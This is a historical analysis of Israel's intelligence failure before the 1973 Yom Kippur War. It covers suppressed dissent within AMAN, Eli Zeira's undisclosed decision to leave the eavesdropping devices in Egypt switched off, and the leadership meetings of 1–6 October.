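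In the north, Mann concluded from Syria's reinforcements that Syria was preparing for war. AMAN interpreted them as a precaution against an Israeli attack. Mann was senior enough to hold his own view within the command, but he got on badly with Shalev. He later testified that the Research Department was out of touch with how his own staff saw the front. His assessment did not reach AMAN's leadership either.

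Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, tracked changes in the Egyptian navy and concluded that they did not fit an exercise. Bob, reporting on testimony that Israel later released, writes that Luntz warned the navy's commander, Benjamin Telem, on 30 September. The warning stayed inside the navy.

### Dissent inside AMAN

Avi'ezer Ya'ari ran the Research Department's Syria branch. On 30 September a Mossad source whom Israel considered reliable warned that Egypt would attack the next day and that Syria would take part. Bar-Joseph writes that Ya'ari passed the warning to Northern Command's intelligence officer that night on his own initiative, and that the command went on alert. When 1 October passed without war, Shalev reprimanded him.

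On 1 October Egypt opened the exercise that served as cover for its attack. When the source's handlers questioned him again the next day, he said that the operation would start as an exercise and turn into an attack if Israel gave a pretext. This was vaguer than his first report and wrong about the pretext, but it described what Egypt was doing quite well. By then Ya'ari had learned what could happen to an analyst who passed on a warning before AMAN had approved it.

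Albert Soudai, who headed the political section of the Egypt branch, also doubted that the probability of war was low, but his superior, Yonah Bendman, was convinced that it was. Bar-Joseph explains that Shalev and his two deputies had no research experience on Egypt, so the department deferred to Bendman on Egyptian intentions. Zeira relied on him too. To change the estimate, Soudai therefore had to persuade Bendman, and he failed.

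Yoel Ben-Porat, the commander of the signals unit, could speak to Zeira directly. He told the Agranat Commission that activity in the Gulf of Suez had spread beyond the area where Egypt was supposed to be exercising. *Israel had enough info to prepare for 1973 Yom Kippur war* (Cohen, 2014) reports that Ben-Porat asked Zeira to let him call up 100 to 150 reservists to improve the unit's coverage and help determine whether the activity was an exercise.

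Zeira refused Ben-Porat's request to call up reservists. He said that the task of intelligence was to "protect the nerves of the country", and that he would not permit "even a quarter of a reservist". Ben-Porat was asking only for the means to check the estimate, which would have required very little compared with mobilising the army, but Zeira treated the request as if it were the first step towards a public alarm.

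On 3 October Ben-Porat received an intercepted report so striking that he translated it himself. The report used the word "war" and linked it to the evacuation of Russian advisers. He testified that the army could have called up its reserves within an hour of that report.

His testimony needs some allowance for hindsight. He was answering a charge that his unit had supplied too little information about war, so he had good reason to stress how clear the intercept had been. By his own account, he had also told Zeira that he accepted the researchers' view of the exercise and only wanted to guard against a mistake. Even this milder doubt did not change what AMAN told the government.

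### The review of 5 October

On the morning of Friday 5 October, about a day before the war, AMAN issued a long review of military activity in Egypt and Syria. Several branches of the Research Department wrote it together with air force and naval intelligence. Bar-Joseph judges that it contained almost all the main signs that AMAN had defined in advance as indicating preparations for war. The review and his summary of it include the following:

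- Egypt had taken up a full emergency deployment along the Canal, larger than any that AMAN had seen before.
- Since the middle of September, Egyptian troops had improved 70 of the 85 ramps down to the water in one sector of the Canal.
- The Egyptian air force had stopped its courses and ordered brigade commanders to be in their operations rooms from first light on 5 October.
- The Egyptian navy had ordered its men to paint over windows for a blackout, and soldiers had permission, or perhaps orders, not to fast during Ramadan.
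- Syria was completing various preparations by 5 and 6 October.
- The Soviet Union was hurriedly flying families and some of its experts out of both countries, and most of its ships had left Egyptian ports.

The assessment came at the end, in paragraph 40. The analysts granted that the deployment at the Canal appeared to show signs of an offensive. But to the best of their judgement, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces with Israel, so they considered the probability that it meant to resume fighting low.

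In paragraph 41, the analysts attributed Syria's measures to a growing fear of an Israeli attack and rated an independent Syrian attack as unlikely. In paragraph 43, they accepted that the Soviet Union might be evacuating its people because it expected Egypt and Syria to attack, but they considered such an attack improbable.

In the central step of paragraph 40, the analysts relied on their existing belief about how Egypt judged its own strength. They cited no evidence for that step in the body of the review, such as a new report that Sadat still thought himself too weak or an Egyptian order that made sense only in an exercise. They then based their conclusion about Syria on their conclusion about Egypt and used both to discount what the Soviet Union seemed to know, so anyone who doubted the initial belief about Egypt had no reason to accept the rest.

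The analysts changed their explanation of Egypt's behaviour without changing the estimate. On 30 September they wrote that the troop movements, reserve call-ups and fortification work might look like warning signs but were connected only with Egypt's exercise. On 2 October they wrote that the transfer of 1,500 tons of ammunition to the front might be practice for the supply services. They apparently never addressed in writing the sparse radio traffic, which was unlike that of earlier exercises.

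By 5 October an exercise could no longer explain all the evidence, so the analysts added that Egypt feared an Israeli attack during the exercise and Ramadan. Bar-Joseph points out that they had no information to support their claim that Egypt and Syria were afraid.

Egypt was trying hard to mislead AMAN's analysts, which should count somewhat in their favor. For example, it allowed officers to sign up for the pilgrimage to Mecca in mid-October, and AMAN took this as evidence that the army was following its routine. But the analysts should have asked what they would expect to see if the exercise were a cover story, and their own review contained most of the answer.

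Bar-Joseph reports that by 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who worked on Egypt and Syria thought war was either certain or highly likely. None of the political and military leaders who received the review knew this, so they took paragraph 40 as the agreed view of Israel's only body of analysts.

Bob reports that Bendman, however, testified that most analysts still thought on 5 October that the build-up was an exercise, partly because AMAN had been right about a similar build-up in May. Bendman had an interest in saying so, since it made his own error a common one. Bar-Joseph writes that Bendman ruled out war until it began, so he was probably the sixth analyst.

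The count of five is still open to doubt. In his 1998 study, Bar-Joseph described the disagreements within the Research Department as limited and wrote that several analysts had a "gut feeling" that the estimate was wrong, which is weaker than thinking war highly likely. Officers who had suspected the truth may have remembered their suspicions as firmer than they were, and the official inquiry did little to settle the matter while memories were fresh. Bar-Joseph notes that it heard only five officers from the department and gave about four pages, out of thousands, to how the department worked.

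The weaker version would still have mattered to a minister. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five analysts put the chance of war at 40% and the sixth put it at 5%. Their average would be about 34%. If the five put it at 70%, the average would be about 59%. "Low" would be a poor summary of either average, and a one-in-three chance of invasion could justify a call-up that a 5% chance would not.

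At about a quarter past five that afternoon, Ben-Porat's unit deciphered a cable from Iraq's ambassador in Moscow. He reported that the evacuation had begun because Egypt and Syria had told the Soviet Union they intended to go to war. Bar-Joseph writes that Zeira, who was sure no war was coming, ordered the report held back on its way to Elazar.

In his study of the episode, Amos Gilboa, who later headed research at AMAN, calls this cable a piece of "golden" intelligence that Israel missed. The description is apt because AMAN's analysts tended to discount anything short of direct proof, believing that their sources at the top of the Egyptian state were too good to miss a decision for war. The cable came close to that proof, though it was a diplomat's second-hand account and not an Egyptian order. Elazar should have been able to judge its value for himself.

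### Rank, secrecy and the single text

Three different mechanisms kept all this from changing the estimate. Ending any one of them would have left the other two in place.

Rank was the simplest filter on dissent. A junior officer's views went through his superior, who could block them if he disagreed, as Gedalia did with Siman-Tov's papers. At the top of AMAN, Zeira likewise withheld the Moscow cable from the chief of staff. The Mossad could in principle bypass Zeira, but its people did not always see this as their role. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* reports that the commission asked Eini, a Mossad aide, why he had not passed a warning of war to the government at once. He answered that this was Military Intelligence's task. He reached Meir's military secretary only the next day, hours before the attack.

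Rank also discouraged people from speaking up. Zeira's nephew Yosef, an intelligence officer, described an atmosphere that intimidated dissenters, and testified that he had to leave a meeting because he would not retract an opposing view. Accounts differ on how far Zeira's own character created this atmosphere. In 1998 Bar-Joseph listed Zeira's overbearing style among the causes, along with the analysts' reluctance to challenge a small, close group of seniors who shared the best material. By 2023 he thought that group behaviour was not an adequate explanation, and that the root cause was two individuals, Zeira and Bendman.

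Secrecy kept facts from the people best placed to use them. Hussein risked his throne by meeting Meir, so there were sound reasons to tell very few people. But this meant Mann could not compare the king's account with his own observations, and Ya'ari's branch heard of it only because Keniezer broke with routine. An officer who lacked such facts was also easy to dismiss, because his seniors could assume he would agree with them if he had the same information.

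Officers without access to the most secret sources sometimes judged better. Mann and Luntz looked at guns and ships near the front and asked what an army or navy would need them for. The Research Department interpreted the same evidence according to what it believed Sadat was thinking. Bendman told the commission that his branch examined the estimate "from Cairo's point of view", which Bar-Joseph cites as an example of how senior analysts discounted reports from the front line.

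Even Marwan may have added to the false confidence of those who saw his reports. The facts he reported pointed to war in late September or early October, but Bar-Joseph notes that Marwan gave his personal opinions separately, and in these he doubted until the eve of the war that Sadat was serious.

The advantage of Mann and Luntz was that they reached their views separately from the Research Department, not that they had less information. Gedalia was also a field officer, yet he accepted the conception completely, while Keniezer heard Hussein's secret warning directly and understood it. Mann and Luntz's independence could have helped Israel only if somebody had compared their views with AMAN's.

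Ministers could not make such a comparison because AMAN issued one agreed text, which analysts called the "research opinion". It gave leaders a single estimate, sometimes a categorical one, and left out the disagreements behind it. Bar-Joseph thinks the distortion was unintended. There is a case for the practice, since a busy prime minister needs an answer she can act on, and a list of every analyst's doubts might leave her no wiser.

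Of the three mechanisms, issuing a single text with no recorded dissent probably did the most harm on 5 October. By then the senior analysts themselves had doubts, and they had most of the secret material and did not need a superior to carry their papers to headquarters. Adding a sentence after paragraph 40 to say that most of them expected war would have required no new source or agency. A minister who read the review closely could have noticed that its conclusion went against its evidence, but he could not have known that most of the senior analysts had noticed this too.

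## The listening devices that ministers thought were switched on

The leaders who received AMAN's review on 5 October had another reason to trust its conclusion. They believed that Israel was tapping the Egyptian army's telephone lines and that the taps had picked up no sign of war. But Zeira had kept the devices off for most of that week without telling the leaders.

### What the devices were

Officials called the devices the "special means of collection." Israel still keeps their exact nature secret, so the public descriptions come from journalists. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* quotes the American writer Howard Blum, who describes battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable connections under the sand outside Cairo. The devices came on when AMAN's signals unit sent a signal to a transmitter hidden nearby. Operators in Israel could then listen to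 live calls and to conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood.

Abraham Rabinovich, a historian of the war, gives a slightly different account in The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War* (2026). He writes that a helicopter took technicians and a commando escort into Egypt one night in the spring of 1973, where they tapped the telephones of units that would help prepare for a war. That date is hard to reconcile with the summer of 1972, when Ben-Porat, the signals unit's commander, promised Meir timely warning. According to Israel Hayom, he was relying on the special means when he made that promise, so Israel may have planted devices more than once.

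Listening was risky because the Egyptians might find a device and remove it, or leave it in place and feed it false information. The batteries also did not last long, and replacing them meant sending commandos back into Egypt.

Zeira told the Agranat Commission that he saw the devices as insurance. His researchers had given him a picture that seemed logical, and he had asked himself, "where is my insurance in case the research people are wrong?" He reasoned that he could turn to certain excellent sources to find out whether the conception still held. The plan was sensible because what a tapped telephone line picked up did not depend on anyone's theory about Sadat.

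In May 1973, Egypt held an exercise called Tahrir 23 and Israel prepared for war. Israeli operators used the devices to listen in and found evidence that it really was an exercise. The defence leadership became confident that the devices would give at least 48 hours' warning of a war, enough to call up the reserves. But the operators had only recognised an exercise, and nobody yet knew what they would hear before a real attack or how early they would hear it.

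That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom reports that it had no direct link to the special means, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*, a summary of Bar-Joseph's research, reports that one of the special means fell into Egyptian hands. Either way, AMAN became very careful, and from June it ran the devices only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they still worked. Only Zeira could order their use. The ministers and generals who were counting on 48 hours' warning apparently did not learn of this.

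### The first week of October

Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed AMAN's Collection Department, wanted the devices on as Egypt's October exercise began. He told the commission that he had asked Zeira two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday, as Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Digli asked because the situation was unusual and he wanted to get the most out of his equipment, though he had not thought war was imminent.

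Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* gives more of his testimony. When Digli saw that camouflage nets were coming off tanks, he called Zeira on the intercom and asked him to turn on the devices in case there was a connection. Zeira told him to keep them off.

Bar-Joseph says that Ben-Porat and Shalev, the head of the Research Department, also wanted the devices on. If he is right, Shalev saw the value of checking even though he thought war unlikely and had dismissed several officers' warnings in the previous days. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the technical unit in charge of the devices, recalls Digli telling Zeira that Israel had built them for just such times of uncertainty.

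Zeira refused for two reasons. He feared that the Egyptians would discover the devices, which was reasonable after the summer, and that Israel would then be without them in a later and perhaps worse crisis. He was also sure that he was watching an exercise. "My criterion for turning them on was a situation of uncertainty," he told the commission. He said he had felt uncertain only twice before the war, first between 30 September and 1 October, after a particular piece of intelligence, and again between 4 and 5 October, when he learned that the Soviet advisers were leaving.

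This criterion defeated the plan that Zeira had described to the commission. The devices were insurance against his researchers being wrong, but he would use them only when he doubted the researchers. If they were wrong and he was confident in them, nothing would prompt him to check. He also applied the criterion inconsistently, since by Digli's account he was already refusing to use the devices on Sunday 30 September. He was familiar with such equipment, having run the Collection Department from 1963 to 1968, according to Ynet's *Eli Zeira, IDF intelligence chief widely blamed for Yom Kippur War failure*.

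Elazar, the chief of staff, did ask Zeira about the sources. According to Ben-Porat, Elazar told him that he had asked twice between 1 and 6 October whether all the sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Digli remembered Elazar telling him something similar after the war. Elazar said that the answer had confused him further, because he knew what the devices could do and took their silence to mean that all was well. Both officers were recalling what Elazar had told them, and both had quarrelled with Zeira over the devices, but their accounts agree with what Elazar himself told the commission.

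On the morning of Friday 5 October, at one of several emergency meetings that day, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

### What they told the commission

Elazar testified that he had not made the decision to leave the devices off and had learned of it only after the war. He said their sole function was to give warning. Galili, a minister whom Meir often consulted, said that Israel's technical achievements had added to the government's self-confidence. Yadin, a former chief of staff and a member of the commission, asked him whether he had been certain that all the devices were on all the time. Galili said he had been completely certain, and asked whether there was evidence that they were not. When Yadin said there was, Galili replied, "I am shocked, not surprised."

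Meir gave the same answer. According to Ynet's *Golda Meir protocols from Agranat Commission released*, she said it had been clear to her that the system was "open", and that she now knew it was not. Dayan said he had been absolutely certain too. He had believed Egypt could not plan a war without Israel finding out, and he told the commission that this belief rested largely on the devices being active.

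All four had something to gain from this testimony, since leaders whose intelligence chief had misinformed them were less to blame for failing to mobilise. But it is still hard to dismiss, because Elazar and Dayan agreed on this point even though they disagreed about much else and blamed each other for the late call-up.

The commission heard Zeira five times, and the last time it confronted him with what the others had said. He agreed that he had turned down Digli's requests. Asked why he had not consulted Elazar, he said it was not in his nature to refer decisions within his own authority to his superiors. One member, Yitzhak Nebenzahl, told him this was "a matter of life and death". Zeira also argued that he had a duty to report only to the chief of staff, so he was not responsible for what Meir and Dayan knew. That defence does not cover Elazar, who was the chief of staff and did not know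 either.

Moshe Landau, a Supreme Court judge on the commission, asked Zeira about his reply to Dayan. Zeira said he had answered the question and had not been referring to the special devices. Censors have removed part of his testimony, so his full explanation is unknown. The uncensored part could be literally true. Ben-Porat's unit also intercepted Egyptian communications by other means, and radio traffic that week was sparse, though that was odd for a large exercise.

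### Whether the devices ran on the last night

In 2013 Zeira offered a different defence. According to The Times of Israel's *40 years on, Yom Kippur War intel chiefs trade barbs*, he said that an officer named Dubi had operated the devices from 1.15 to 11.00 on the morning of Friday 5 October "and he didn't hear a thing". Zeira said he had a document from the operator that proved it. He thought this showed how well Egypt had hidden its plan, even from its own forces.

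The historian Yigal Kipnis supports him on this point. He told Israel Hayom that at 2 p.m. on Friday the operator sent Digli a telegram listing the lines he had listened to and the few, mostly trivial, things he had heard. Kipnis said he was not trying to exonerate Zeira.

Langotsky accepts that the devices were switched on that night but says it was only a technical check, which Zeira had approved on Thursday afternoon and wanted finished by six in the morning. If so, they had been off for at least three hours when Zeira told Dayan that the lines were quiet. Bar-Joseph adds that a fault kept one device running for several hours longer, which might explain part of the disagreement. Digli told the commission that the devices were first used at midnight on Friday, fourteen hours before the war.

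Zeira and Kipnis both argue against the idea of a check, Zeira because a check takes fifteen minutes, not nine hours, and Kipnis because checks were routine and did not need the Director's order. Zeira's argument is weak, because the checks that summer had lasted a few hours each. The telegram is better evidence, but if Digli received it, he knew about Thursday night when he testified and still dated the first use to Friday midnight. He probably did not count Thursday night as proper listening.

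It is also unclear who was listening, which matters because a tap is of little use without someone who knows the speakers' voices. Sefi Ben Yosef, a reserve officer in the signals unit, says that he was the only person who worked on the special means and that nobody called him up before the war. He was on a diving holiday in Eilat. He may exaggerate his importance, since somebody operated the devices on Thursday night. But his account fits Zeira's refusal to let Ben-Porat call up even a few reservists.

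Even if Zeira's account is entirely right, it covers less than ten hours of a week in which his superiors thought the devices were always on. It would make "Totally quiet" a true answer on Friday morning, but it would not explain why he told the commission that he had not been referring to the devices, when he could have said that they were running at the time.

### Whether Zeira deceived his superiors

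Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira knew what Elazar and the ministers believed and chose not to correct them. "In my opinion, it was not a mistake. It was calculated," he told Israel Hayom. In his article *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), he argues that this misunderstanding is the missing explanation for why Israel did not mobilise despite the wealth of information it had. The leaders saw the warnings but thought a better source contradicted them.

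He is less sure about the motive. The Wilson Quarterly quotes him as calling it a mystery that nobody is likely to solve fully. A psychological study suggests that Zeira tolerated ambiguity badly and was very confident of Israel's military superiority. Those traits might explain why he left the devices off, but they do less to explain why he let Elazar think they were on.

Adam Raz, a political scientist, agrees that Zeira misled his superiors, but he doesn't think Dayan was one of those misled. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, he argues that Zeira was serving Dayan's policy. On this account, Dayan wanted any war to begin with an Egyptian and Syrian attack, which Israel would then stop on a new defensive line. Dayan thought the regular forces could hold on their own for the first days, so he did not need to know the exact hour of the attack. Meir and Elazar wanted to defeat the Egyptian army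 and use the victory to reach peace agreements, and Raz thinks this is why Dayan and Zeira kept the information from them.

Raz's theory supplies the motive that Bar-Joseph's lacks, but it is hard to reconcile with Dayan's behaviour. His confidence in July that no general war was coming is odd if he was planning to let Israel be attacked. His question on 5 October is also hard to explain, because if he knew that the devices were off, he must have asked it for the benefit of the others in the room.

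Perhaps Zeira never set out to deceive anyone. He may have thought of the devices as a technical matter within his own authority, answered general questions in general terms, and not considered what his listeners would conclude. His remark to the commission that "we would never discuss such particulars" fits this reading. But this reading is harder to believe if Elazar asked him directly, and twice, whether every source was in use.

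### Whether they would have given warning

Several people who knew the devices think the affair is overblown. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, says they were not part of the system for warning of war and would not have told Israel anything it did not already know. He criticises Zeira for ignoring the warnings Zeira had, not for leaving the devices off. Kipnis argues that the order to turn the exercise into an attack would never have gone over the tapped lines. Egypt knew Israel was listening, he says, so it delivered the order at the last minute and by hand, in paper envelopes.

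Zeira told the commission that the devices gave no sign of war until it began. Uri Naaman, then a young lieutenant in AMAN, says that when they finally came on properly, hours before the war, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing to fight. He says they produced no great secrets ("no gold there") but helped AMAN see through Egypt's deception.

Digli's testimony also counts against the argument about envelopes. According to Gilboa, Digli said that many people in the Egyptian army knew about the war. An army can send its final order by hand, but it is much harder to stop everyone who knows from talking near a telephone. Ephraim Lapid, Digli's deputy, said forty years later that he still did not know what the devices were worth. Probably no one can settle the question without the operators' logs.

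### What silence is worth

Elazar reasoned that if war were coming, the devices would have picked it up, so their silence meant war wasn't coming. This reasoning holds only if the devices were on and Egypt's preparations would have been audible on the lines Israel had tapped.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these two conditions. Suppose a prime minister puts the chance of war at 20% before she hears about the devices. If the devices have an 80% chance of detecting a coming war and never give a false alarm, they will stay silent 20% of the time when war is coming and all of the time when it is not. If they are silent, the chance of war is therefore (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1), or about 5%. The same calculation gives very different results for other states of the devices.

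| State of the devices | Chance of picking up a coming war | Chance of war after silence |
|---|---|---|
| On all week, with Egyptians talking freely | 80% | 5% |
| On for one night | 30% | 15% |
| On all week, with the plan kept off the lines | 20% | 17% |
| Off | 0% | 20% |

Israel's leaders thought their situation was the one in the first row. If Langotsky is right, it was in or near the last row on Friday morning, and if Zeira is right, it was in the second. Shapira and Kipnis's doubts about the devices do not make the leaders' confidence any more reasonable, because silence from a device that could not have detected the war is almost as weak as evidence as silence from one that is off. Kipnis accepts this, and blames the leaders for believing that any source could give them certainty.

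Elazar could not tell which row described his situation. Zeira produced the estimate, decided whether to test it, and reported the result. Digli, Ben-Porat and probably Shalev knew that the devices were off, but they all worked for Zeira, and Elazar asked Zeira instead of them. He might have found out by asking Digli when the devices had last been on and what the operators had heard.

He also had few chances to find out informally. Yariv, Zeira's predecessor, used to stop at the chief of staff's office most evenings to talk over the day's intelligence. Gilboa writes that these visits ended under Zeira, and that he and the chief of staff had no private conversation in the 24 hours before the war.

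The affair has a lesson about how to report intelligence. Gilboa thinks that it was important but holds no special lesson for intelligence work, and he may be right about how to collect intelligence. Zeira had a respectable argument for leaving the devices off, because Israel might have lost a source that it could not easily replace if it used them. But that was no reason to hide from Elazar that they were off, since he already knew that they existed. Telling him would have revealed nothing to Egypt, and he would have known that he could no longer count on 48 hours' warning.

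## Cabinet and army decisions from 1 to 6 October 1973

Elazar began October expecting at least 48 hours' notice of any war. On Monday 1 October, Zeira told the General Staff that Egypt was starting a very large exercise, Tahrir 41, and was moving mechanised divisions, bridging units and paratroopers. He said Egypt did not intend to turn the exercise into a war. He added that the Syrian army was in an emergency deployment unlike any before it, but reasoned that Syria would not go to war because Egypt did not seem to be doing so.

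Shmuel Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, argues that Israel's leaders did not treat the Egyptian and Syrian armies as a concrete risk until 5 October. They accepted AMAN's explanations and relied on Zeira's promise of a warning. They also thought the regular army could hold off an attack until the reserves arrived, but AMAN's monopoly does not explain that belief, because the assurance came from Elazar.

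### The consultation of 3 October

Meir held a consultation on Wednesday 3 October. According to Kipnis, Dayan suggested there that the Egyptians, unlike the Syrians, would now prefer another political round to a military one. Meir answered that she accepted this distinction "one hundred percent".

Some of their reasons came from outside AMAN. Kissinger, who had just become secretary of state, had asked Meir for progress in negotiations, and on 30 September Israel's ambassador in Washington, Simcha Dinitz, gave him her reply. She did not think the military tension was ideal, but she considered an election an inconvenient time for serious talks. Kissinger told Dinitz that a new political effort would begin in January 1974, after Israel had voted. Meir and Dayan assumed that Sadat would wait for it.

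This gave them what looked like a second, independent reason to expect quiet. AMAN thought Egypt was too weak to fight, and the politicians thought it had more to gain by talking. But the political argument depended on what Sadat knew and hoped for, and he had already set the date of the attack. Kipnis points out that Sadat had not been told of the outline Kissinger gave Israel in March, and that after several postponed meetings he had reason to expect more delay once the election was over.

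Nobody in Israel was well placed to test the political argument. AMAN's analysts did not know about the secret contacts. According to the Israel State Archives, several ministers had received no inside information for days when the full cabinet met at noon on 6 October.

### The Soviet evacuation and the meetings of 5 October

On Thursday 4 October an Israeli aircraft photographed the Egyptian front. By that night, analysts saw from the pictures that Egypt's army was in full emergency deployment, with its armour and artillery in position along the Canal. AMAN also learned during the night that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, but could not explain why. At 2.30 in the morning Zamir received a message that Marwan wanted to see him urgently, which included a code word for war.

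Israel's leaders then held four meetings on Friday morning and early afternoon. The table follows the minutes as Shmuel Even quotes them.

| Time | Meeting | Zeira's estimate | What the others decided or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20 | Elazar's office | The Arabs are afraid and will not go to war | Elazar cancels leave in the air force, as he already had in the armoured corps |
| 9.00 | Dayan's weekly meeting | No change, though the evacuation "puts a doubt in me" | Dayan approves Elazar's steps and proposes a message to Washington |
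| 10.00 | Meir's bureau | An attack is "very unlikely" | Meir agrees to the message and to informing more ministers |
| 12.30 | General Staff | "Low and even lower than low" | Elazar announces the highest alert for the regular army |

Zeira called the evacuation the most worrying development but gave a reason to discount it. If the Soviets believed that the Arabs were about to attack, they would approach the Americans, who would approach Israel, and "we would know what it is about". By this reasoning, silence from Washington was reassuring. The argument assumed that the Soviet Union, the Arabs' main arms supplier, would promptly warn the United States, and that the United States would promptly warn Israel.

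By ten o'clock he had another explanation, that perhaps the Russians did expect an attack but were wrong because they did not know the Arabs well enough. This was a bold claim, since Soviet officers had spent years training both armies. It also meant that the evacuation could not count as evidence against the estimate, whatever its cause.

Dayan drew a different conclusion from the same news. He wanted to tell the Americans that Israel now considered an attack more likely than before, and that Egypt's exercise might be a cover for one. He also wanted the Americans to find out what the Arabs intended and to assure the Arabs that Israel had no plans to attack. He would decide what to do next when the Americans replied. He still had doubts, even though Zeira had told him that morning that the Egyptian telephone lines were quiet.

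Two and a half hours after the meeting in Meir's bureau, Zeira gave the generals his most confident estimate of the day, lowering the likelihood of war from "very unlikely" to "lower than low". He had just told them that Syria had practised capturing the Golan, that Egypt had added 300 guns along the Canal, that 11 Soviet transport planes had arrived and that most Soviet vessels had left Alexandria. Ynetnews' *How Israel’s generals were taken by ‘complete surprise’ in 1973* (2018) reports that he also said the situation had "more question marks than 24 hours ago", which should have made him less sure.

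### Elazar's missing proof

Elazar did more than anyone else that day to prepare for the possibility that Zeira was wrong. He told Dayan that if he did not have to make decisions, he would say this was not an attack. But as chief of staff he had to ask whether he could prove it, and he said, "I have no proof that it is not going to be an attack". He also told the General Staff that the Arabs' deployment would serve for attack as well as defence and that they could strike at short notice.

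Elazar therefore raised the regular army to level C, its highest state of alert, and sent regular units to both fronts. He also prepared for an emergency call-up. Israeli radio did not broadcast on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, so the army needed another way to reach reservists. He suggested telephoning people and asking them to turn on Army Radio and tell their neighbours.

He did not ask for the reserves. A call-up needed the ministers' approval, and nobody seems to have proposed one at any of the four meetings. At Meir's meeting, someone said that Israel would get better indications if the Arabs were going to attack. Shmuel Even attributes the remark to Elazar, while *Almost all Yom Kippur War files declassified* (Bachner, 2023) attributes it to Zeira. It fits both men, because Elazar told his generals two hours later that he hoped for a warning if the Arabs had set an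 hour for the attack.

Elazar put the regular army on alert because he could not prove that the Arabs would not attack, but he required proof that they would before calling up the reserves. He therefore applied the stricter test to the measure that mattered most, since the reserves made up three-quarters of the army's strength.

AMAN's wording made the stricter test for mobilising seem natural. If the official estimate of the risk of war was "low", ministers could follow expert advice by doing nothing. Anyone who wanted to mobilise had to show that the experts were mistaken, using evidence that AMAN itself collected and interpreted. AMAN also attributed the Arab build-up to fear of Israel. This made a call-up look dangerous, because mobilising 100,000 men could confirm that fear and start a war.

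The estimate of "low" probability also gave ministers little help in deciding what to do. Shmuel Even defines a risk by how likely an event is and how much damage it would do, and ministers needed both to decide whether to call up the reserves. Suppose *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* the extra loss from meeting it without the reserves, and *C* the loss from a needless call-up. A call-up is then worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* were twenty times *C*, Israel should mobilise at any probability above 5%. A 10% chance of attack would ordinarily be called low, but it would be twice that threshold.

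The vague wording also hid a disagreement between Elazar and Zeira. Elazar told the General Staff that war "today or tomorrow" was less likely than no war. Shmuel Even interprets this as a real probability, though below 50%, and Zeira's "lower than low" as one barely above zero. These estimates might have called for opposite decisions, yet both men could say that they did not expect war, and Elazar could say that he accepted AMAN's assessment. Neither Elazar nor the ministers knew that most of AMAN's senior analysts now expected war.

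A numerical probability might have led somebody to ask Zeira how he could rule out 10%, and to compare his answer with Elazar's. It still might not have helped, because Zeira could have said "2%" with the same confidence. The ministers waited for near-certainty. In a television address on the first evening of the war, Dayan explained that Israel had not mobilised until it was certain that war would break out (Israel State Archives, *From low probability to Yom Kippur War*, 2014).

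### Friday evening

The message to Washington went out that evening. Mordechai Gazit, the director-general of Meir's office, gave two possible reasons for the tension: Egypt and Syria were afraid of an Israeli attack, or at least one of them meant to attack. He asked Kissinger to tell both countries and the Soviet Union that Israel did not intend to attack but would respond with all its strength if either country attacked. Kissinger's assistant, Brent Scowcroft, replied that American intelligence also thought the deployments were defensive, though he could not make sense of the Soviet planes.

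By then AMAN had the explanation for the planes that Zeira, Elazar and Dayan had all been seeking since the morning. It was in an intercepted cable about the coming war, which Zeira held back. Gross (2020), in *Declassified*, reports that the cable reached AMAN at 4.45 that afternoon.

Zeira later told the Agranat Commission that he did not remember delaying the message. He suggested that AMAN had not thought it added anything to the existing assessment, and that he might have been hoping for something more significant. The first reason is hard to accept, since only hours before the delay he had told the generals that he did not know why the planes had come. AMAN circulated a report based on the message at 6.35 the next morning, after Marwan's warning had already arrived.

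### Marwan's warning

Zamir met Marwan in London late on Friday evening. His telegram, which the State Archives published in translation as *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, began with the news that Egypt and Syria would attack together on Saturday "towards evening". Marwan put the chance at 99%, because Sadat could still change his mind with his "finger on the button".

Israel could check much of the telegram. Marwan said that Egyptian destroyers had moved to Tobruk in Libya, as the plan required. Egyptian airliners due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had left for Benghazi that day without their passengers. He confirmed that the exercise was the cover for the attack, and said that Sadat had chosen the date partly because it was a Jewish holiday.

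Zamir asked Marwan why Egypt would start a war now and spoil its chances of an understanding with Kissinger. Marwan agreed that it made no sense, but said that nobody in Egypt hoped for anything from the political contacts. His report about the contacts contradicted the view that Meir had accepted "one hundred percent" on Wednesday. Zamir's question suggests that he had shared that view, so even the Mossad, which had the better source, was not free of the politicians' assumption.

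The Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not reacted to their preparations. Marwan thought Israel might still prevent the war by publishing the plan, which would prove to Egypt's commanders that they had lost the advantage of surprise. Zamir recommended considering this.

Lior telephoned Meir at 3.50 on Saturday morning. She answered, "I knew that this would happen, Israel – what do we do now?" *'Odds of war lower than low'* (Gross, 2018) reports that in 2013 Zamir complained that Meir's military secretary had kept his message from her for ten hours. The times do not support his complaint, at least for the news from London. The meeting with Marwan was due to start at ten the previous evening, and Meir heard the outcome less than six hours after that.

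### The meeting at 8.05

Elazar wanted to mobilise the reserves and strike first. At 5.40 he asked Dayan for permission to attack either the airfields in both Egypt and Syria or Syria's airfields and Egypt's missiles. According to Kipnis, Dayan replied, "The answer is no." They also disagreed about the reserves, and they took both questions to Meir at 8.05, more than four hours after Lior's call.

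Kalman and Di-Nur (2013), who published the annotated minutes of that meeting, remark that Dayan began with lesser matters, though time was short. He discussed Arab workers from the occupied territories, the evacuation of about thirty children from the Golan and what to do about Jordan's radar. Meir wanted the children to leave at once and not on the eve of the operation, and Elazar told her, "We are already on the eve of the operation."

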